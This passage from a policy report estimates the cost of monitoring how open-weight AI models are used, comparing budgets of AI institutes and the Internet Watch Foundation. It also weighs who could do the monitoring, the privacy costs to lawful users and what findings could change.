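| UK AI Security Institute | Tests advanced models and studies their risks | £66 million in 2025–26 | Over 100 technical staff |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests advanced models | $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Less than a third of the UK institute's |
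| Internet Watch Foundation | Assesses reports of child sexual abuse material and gets it removed | £7.2 million in the year to March 2025 | 75 on average |

The British figures come from DSIT, the UK's science and technology ministry, which plans to give the institute £60 million a year until 2029–30. The institute has tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT's latest annual report. The American budget is from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, and the staff comparison is from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

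Both institutes mainly study what models can do, so their budgets are a poor guide to the cost of monitoring how people use models. American politicians also disagree about how much CAISI needs. A bill in Congress would give it $20 million a year, but FedScoop reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows a request for $28 million in fiscal 2027.

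The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, is a better precedent for investigating harm. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, its staff assessed 451,210 reports that year. That works out to about £16 per report based on its latest annual spending, though the two figures cover only partly overlapping periods. Tracing an image or email to a particular model would cost far more, because an analyst can judge an image by looking at it but may need days to find out how it was made.

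Costs can also rise quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation's spending grew from £3.7 million to £7.2 million in four years, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history INTERNET WATCH FOUNDATION*.

### An illustrative budget

The table below shows the estimated yearly cost of monitoring the most popular open-weight models at three levels. Each level includes the work of the level before.

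| Cost | Public records and scans only | With data from hubs and hosts | With investigators and surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $0.9 million (6 people) | $2.1 million (14 people) | $5.1 million (34 people) |
| Data from an internet-scanning company | $0.1 million | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| Computing and secure storage | $0.2 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Payments to ten companies for preparing data | None | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
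| 5,000 telephone interviews | None | None | $0.25 million |
| 300 visits to organisations | None | None | $0.9 million |
| Five outside research projects | None | None | $1.25 million |
| **Estimated total** | **$1.2 million** | **$3.7 million** | **$9.1 million** |

At the first level, engineers would collect hub records and scan results, and analysts would look for new derivatives and signs of misuse. The second level would add privacy lawyers, security staff and people to combine the companies' data, and the third would add investigators and interviewers.

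The estimates assume that each employee costs $150,000 a year, including office and support costs. The Internet Watch Foundation's total spending was about £96,000 per employee, or roughly $125,000 at $1.30 to the pound, and engineers with AI skills usually cost more. The prices for scan data and for companies' help are guesses, and real contracts could differ widely.

The first level's computing budget would pay for 200,000 hours on rented machines at $1 an hour. If comparing two models' weights takes one minute, the team could check 40,000 uploads against 300 possible ancestors each, so it would have to limit its checks to the most popular or suspicious uploads.

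The budget allows $50 for each telephone interview, about 15 times what a call cost in Telangana, because interviewers would first have to find the right person in organisations across many countries. It also allows $3,000 for each visit, the middle of SAVE's range for Afghanistan, and $250,000 for each research project. The project figure is close to the £200,000 limit for grants from the UK institute's Challenge Fund, reported in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

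Each level would answer different parts of the five questions about use:

| Question | Public records and scans only | With data from hubs and hosts | With investigators and surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds a copy? | Accounts that publish derivatives | Also the approximate number of downloaders | Also the names of organisations that take part |
| How much do people run it? | Brokers' rankings and a count of open servers | Also nearly exact totals for hosts that share data | Also estimates of self-hosted use by organisations that answer |
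| Who runs it? | Very little | Types of customers at these hosts | Also sectors and countries of organisations that answer |
| For what purpose? | Clues from the names and labels of derivatives | Also topics of hosted requests, where customers agree | Also survey answers and evidence from investigations |
| With what harm? | Cases that others have published | Also accounts that hosts have banned | Also details of new cases, but not the total number |

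Moving from the first level to the second probably gives the best value, because for another $2.5 million the team could replace weak indirect evidence about hosted use with the hosts' own counts. The third level costs much more and depends on whether people are willing to answer, but it is the only one that would regularly produce new evidence of harm.

Visits are far too expensive for measuring rare misuse. Ruling out a harmful share above one in 100,000 would take roughly 300,000 visits, which would cost about $900 million at $3,000 each.

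Salaries are the largest uncertainty at every level. If each employee cost $300,000, the highest total would rise from $9.1 million to $14.2 million, still less than a fifth of the UK institute's planned budget. The totals leave out the cost of removing models from hubs, which the hubs would pay.

### Who could do the work?

| Possible monitor | Access | Reason to monitor | Problem with independence |
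|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own hosted service and its knowledge of the model | To find faults and plan new models | Bad findings could harm its reputation |
| Hub | Download logs, accounts and published derivatives | To keep malware and illegal material off its site | It wants developers to keep publishing there |
| Host | Request counts, customer accounts and sometimes prompts | To bill customers and stop abuse | Its customers may leave if it watches them closely |
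| Researchers | Public records, scans and whatever companies share | To publish results | They may rely on the companies they study for data |
| Government | Potentially company records and police evidence | To protect the public and plan policy | Political leaders may influence what it studies or publishes |

None of the groups that could do the monitoring has all three of good access, a strong reason to look and full independence. Hosts know the most about how people use models, but they see only their own customers' use. Developers understand their models best and could run tests that require secret keys or training records, but outsiders would have to trust the results. Researchers have done much of the useful public work so far, but the most detailed download study relied on Hugging Face's internal records, and four of the company's employees worked on it.

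A separate organisation could combine these groups' data. The Internet Watch Foundation shows how it might raise money without belonging to any one company. Subscriptions, mostly from the internet industry, made up £4.9 million of the foundation's £7.0 million income in the year to March 2025, according to its *Trustees Annual Report*. The industry fills three of its 11 board seats, and the chair is independent. A similar body for open-weight models could charge hubs, hosts and developers, and let outsiders check its methods. It would have to avoid relying too much on one large member, which could threaten to leave over an embarrassing finding.

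A government could provide steadier funding and ask the police for help, but it might monitor only what interests it politically. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy and that much of this use was "hard to track". Its recommendations include a section called "Know What Is Running". The aim is sensible, but a programme that tracked only Chinese models would have missed the propaganda network CopyCop, which probably used Meta's Llama.

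### What became of the American plan to collect evidence

The US government had a plan for this kind of work two years earlier. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, part of its 2024 study of open-weight models, considered restricting them, promoting them, or monitoring them closely while keeping the ability to respond. NTIA chose monitoring and recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence of risks and benefits, then act on it if necessary. The government would not restrict the publication of weights for now, but would keep the option of restricting some kinds of model later.

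CAISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is the part of the government best placed to evaluate such evidence. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. In April 2026, the White House removed its new director after four days, and his successor resigned in July after about three months, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

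CAISI's findings also became harder for outsiders to use. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that in June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. It kept testing models and sharing results inside the government. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

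Secrecy can be justified, since a detailed account of how a model helps hackers could help more of them. But developers, hubs and hosts run most of the systems where someone could respond to a finding, and they can't respond to findings they haven't seen. The House committee's complaint that use is hard to track also suggests that the first part of NTIA's plan, collecting evidence, was still mostly undone.

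Straight Arrow News reports that government officials discussed putting several Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist, warning American firms about those companies' models, and making hosts liable for security breaches. They dropped these ideas because they feared harming innovation. Better figures on how many American firms used these models, and for what, would have made it easier to judge how dangerous the models were and whether the fear was justified.

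### What monitoring costs lawful users

Most people observed by a monitoring programme will have done nothing wrong. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has urged American lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that businesses in many industries benefit from them, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Heavy reporting duties could offset some of those savings. If 100,000 organisations each spent four hours a year on a compulsory report, at $50 an hour, the total cost to them would be $20 million, more than twice the estimated price of the most expensive monitoring programme above. A voluntary survey of 5,000 organisations would cost them far less and could still give good estimates of common uses.

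Automatic searches for misuse would also flag many innocent people. Suppose 100 of a host's million customers commit fraud, and the host uses a program that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 fraudsters and 9,999 innocent customers. If an employee spent an hour on each case, checking them all would take about six people a full year and cost nearly $900,000. The host would also have examined the private requests of almost 10,000 people without good reason.

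Lists of users bring a different danger, because others may want the information in them. Aid agencies, for example, collect names, addresses and sometimes fingerprints to make sure help reaches the right people. In January 2022, the International Committee of the Red Cross disclosed that hackers had broken into servers with data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people, including some separated from their families by war. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that the UN refugee agency had collected data on Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, and that the Bangladeshi government had passed it to Myanmar, the country they had fled. The agency denied acting improperly.

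SAVE's *Monitoring aid in insecure environments* (2016) warns that monitoring technology can endanger aid workers and recipients because armed groups often associate it with spyware.

A register of people who run open-weight models could cause similar harm. A human rights group might run a model offline so that its government cannot read its notes on witnesses. If a developer's register included the group's name and stated purpose, the government could learn about the project by stealing or demanding the register. People with the best reasons for secrecy might then decide not to register, or not to use the model at all.

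A monitoring programme can reduce these risks by collecting less. Hosts could share the number of requests by country and topic without sharing names or prompts, and leave out any group with fewer than, say, 50 customers. Hubs could replace account names with codes, as Hugging Face already does for developers, and change the codes each year so that nobody could follow one user for long. Investigators could ask for more detail when they had evidence of a particular crime. These limits would make some patterns harder to find but would hardly affect estimates of how much people use a model or what they commonly use it for.

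### What findings can change

Even when nobody can recall a model, findings about its use can still help to prevent harm.

Developers can use the findings when they decide how to release their next model. After Black Forest Labs released its image model Flux in 2024, many of the new adapters on Civitai targeted identifiable people. The company could not stop people from using Flux this way, but it could test whether a later model was as easy to adapt for deepfakes, or delay publishing that model's weights. Evidence of benefits can also inform release decisions. If surveys found that hundreds of clinics relied on a model offline, a developer planning to offer its next model only through an API would know that the change would hurt those clinics.

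Hubs can remove models whose main purpose is abuse, and monitoring could show whether removal works. If a hub deleted 100 deepfake models and copies of 90 reappeared within a week, it would need a better way to recognise re-uploaded models. If only five reappeared, removal would be worth the effort.

Platforms and software companies can defend against misuse without knowing who holds the model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and platforms can use a list of hashes to recognise known abuse material when someone tries to share it. This works whether the image came from a camera, a closed model or an open-weight one. The Internet Watch Foundation added 317,101 images and videos to its hash list in 2025. Software companies can likewise look first for a certain kind of flaw if investigators learn that criminals use a model to search for it.

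Prosecutors need much more specific evidence, because a survey that finds fraud in 1% of deployments doesn't identify who committed it. A host's records, a seized computer or an attacker's exposed files might, and a trained investigator would know which of these to seek. Prosecutions could deter others, at least those who fear being traced.

The $9.1 million programme could be worthwhile even if it rarely prompted such actions. With a one in five chance each year of leading to a useful action that nobody would otherwise have taken, it would pay for itself if that action prevented more than about $45 million of harm. Neither the chance nor the amount of harm prevented is known, and the chance would be close to zero if nobody were ready to use the findings. SAVE describes agencies in Somalia that wanted more monitoring data but had not worked out how they would use it. A monitoring body could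 avoid this by making agreements in advance. For example, a hub might promise to review any reported model within two days, and a developer might promise to publish its response to any serious fault before releasing another model.
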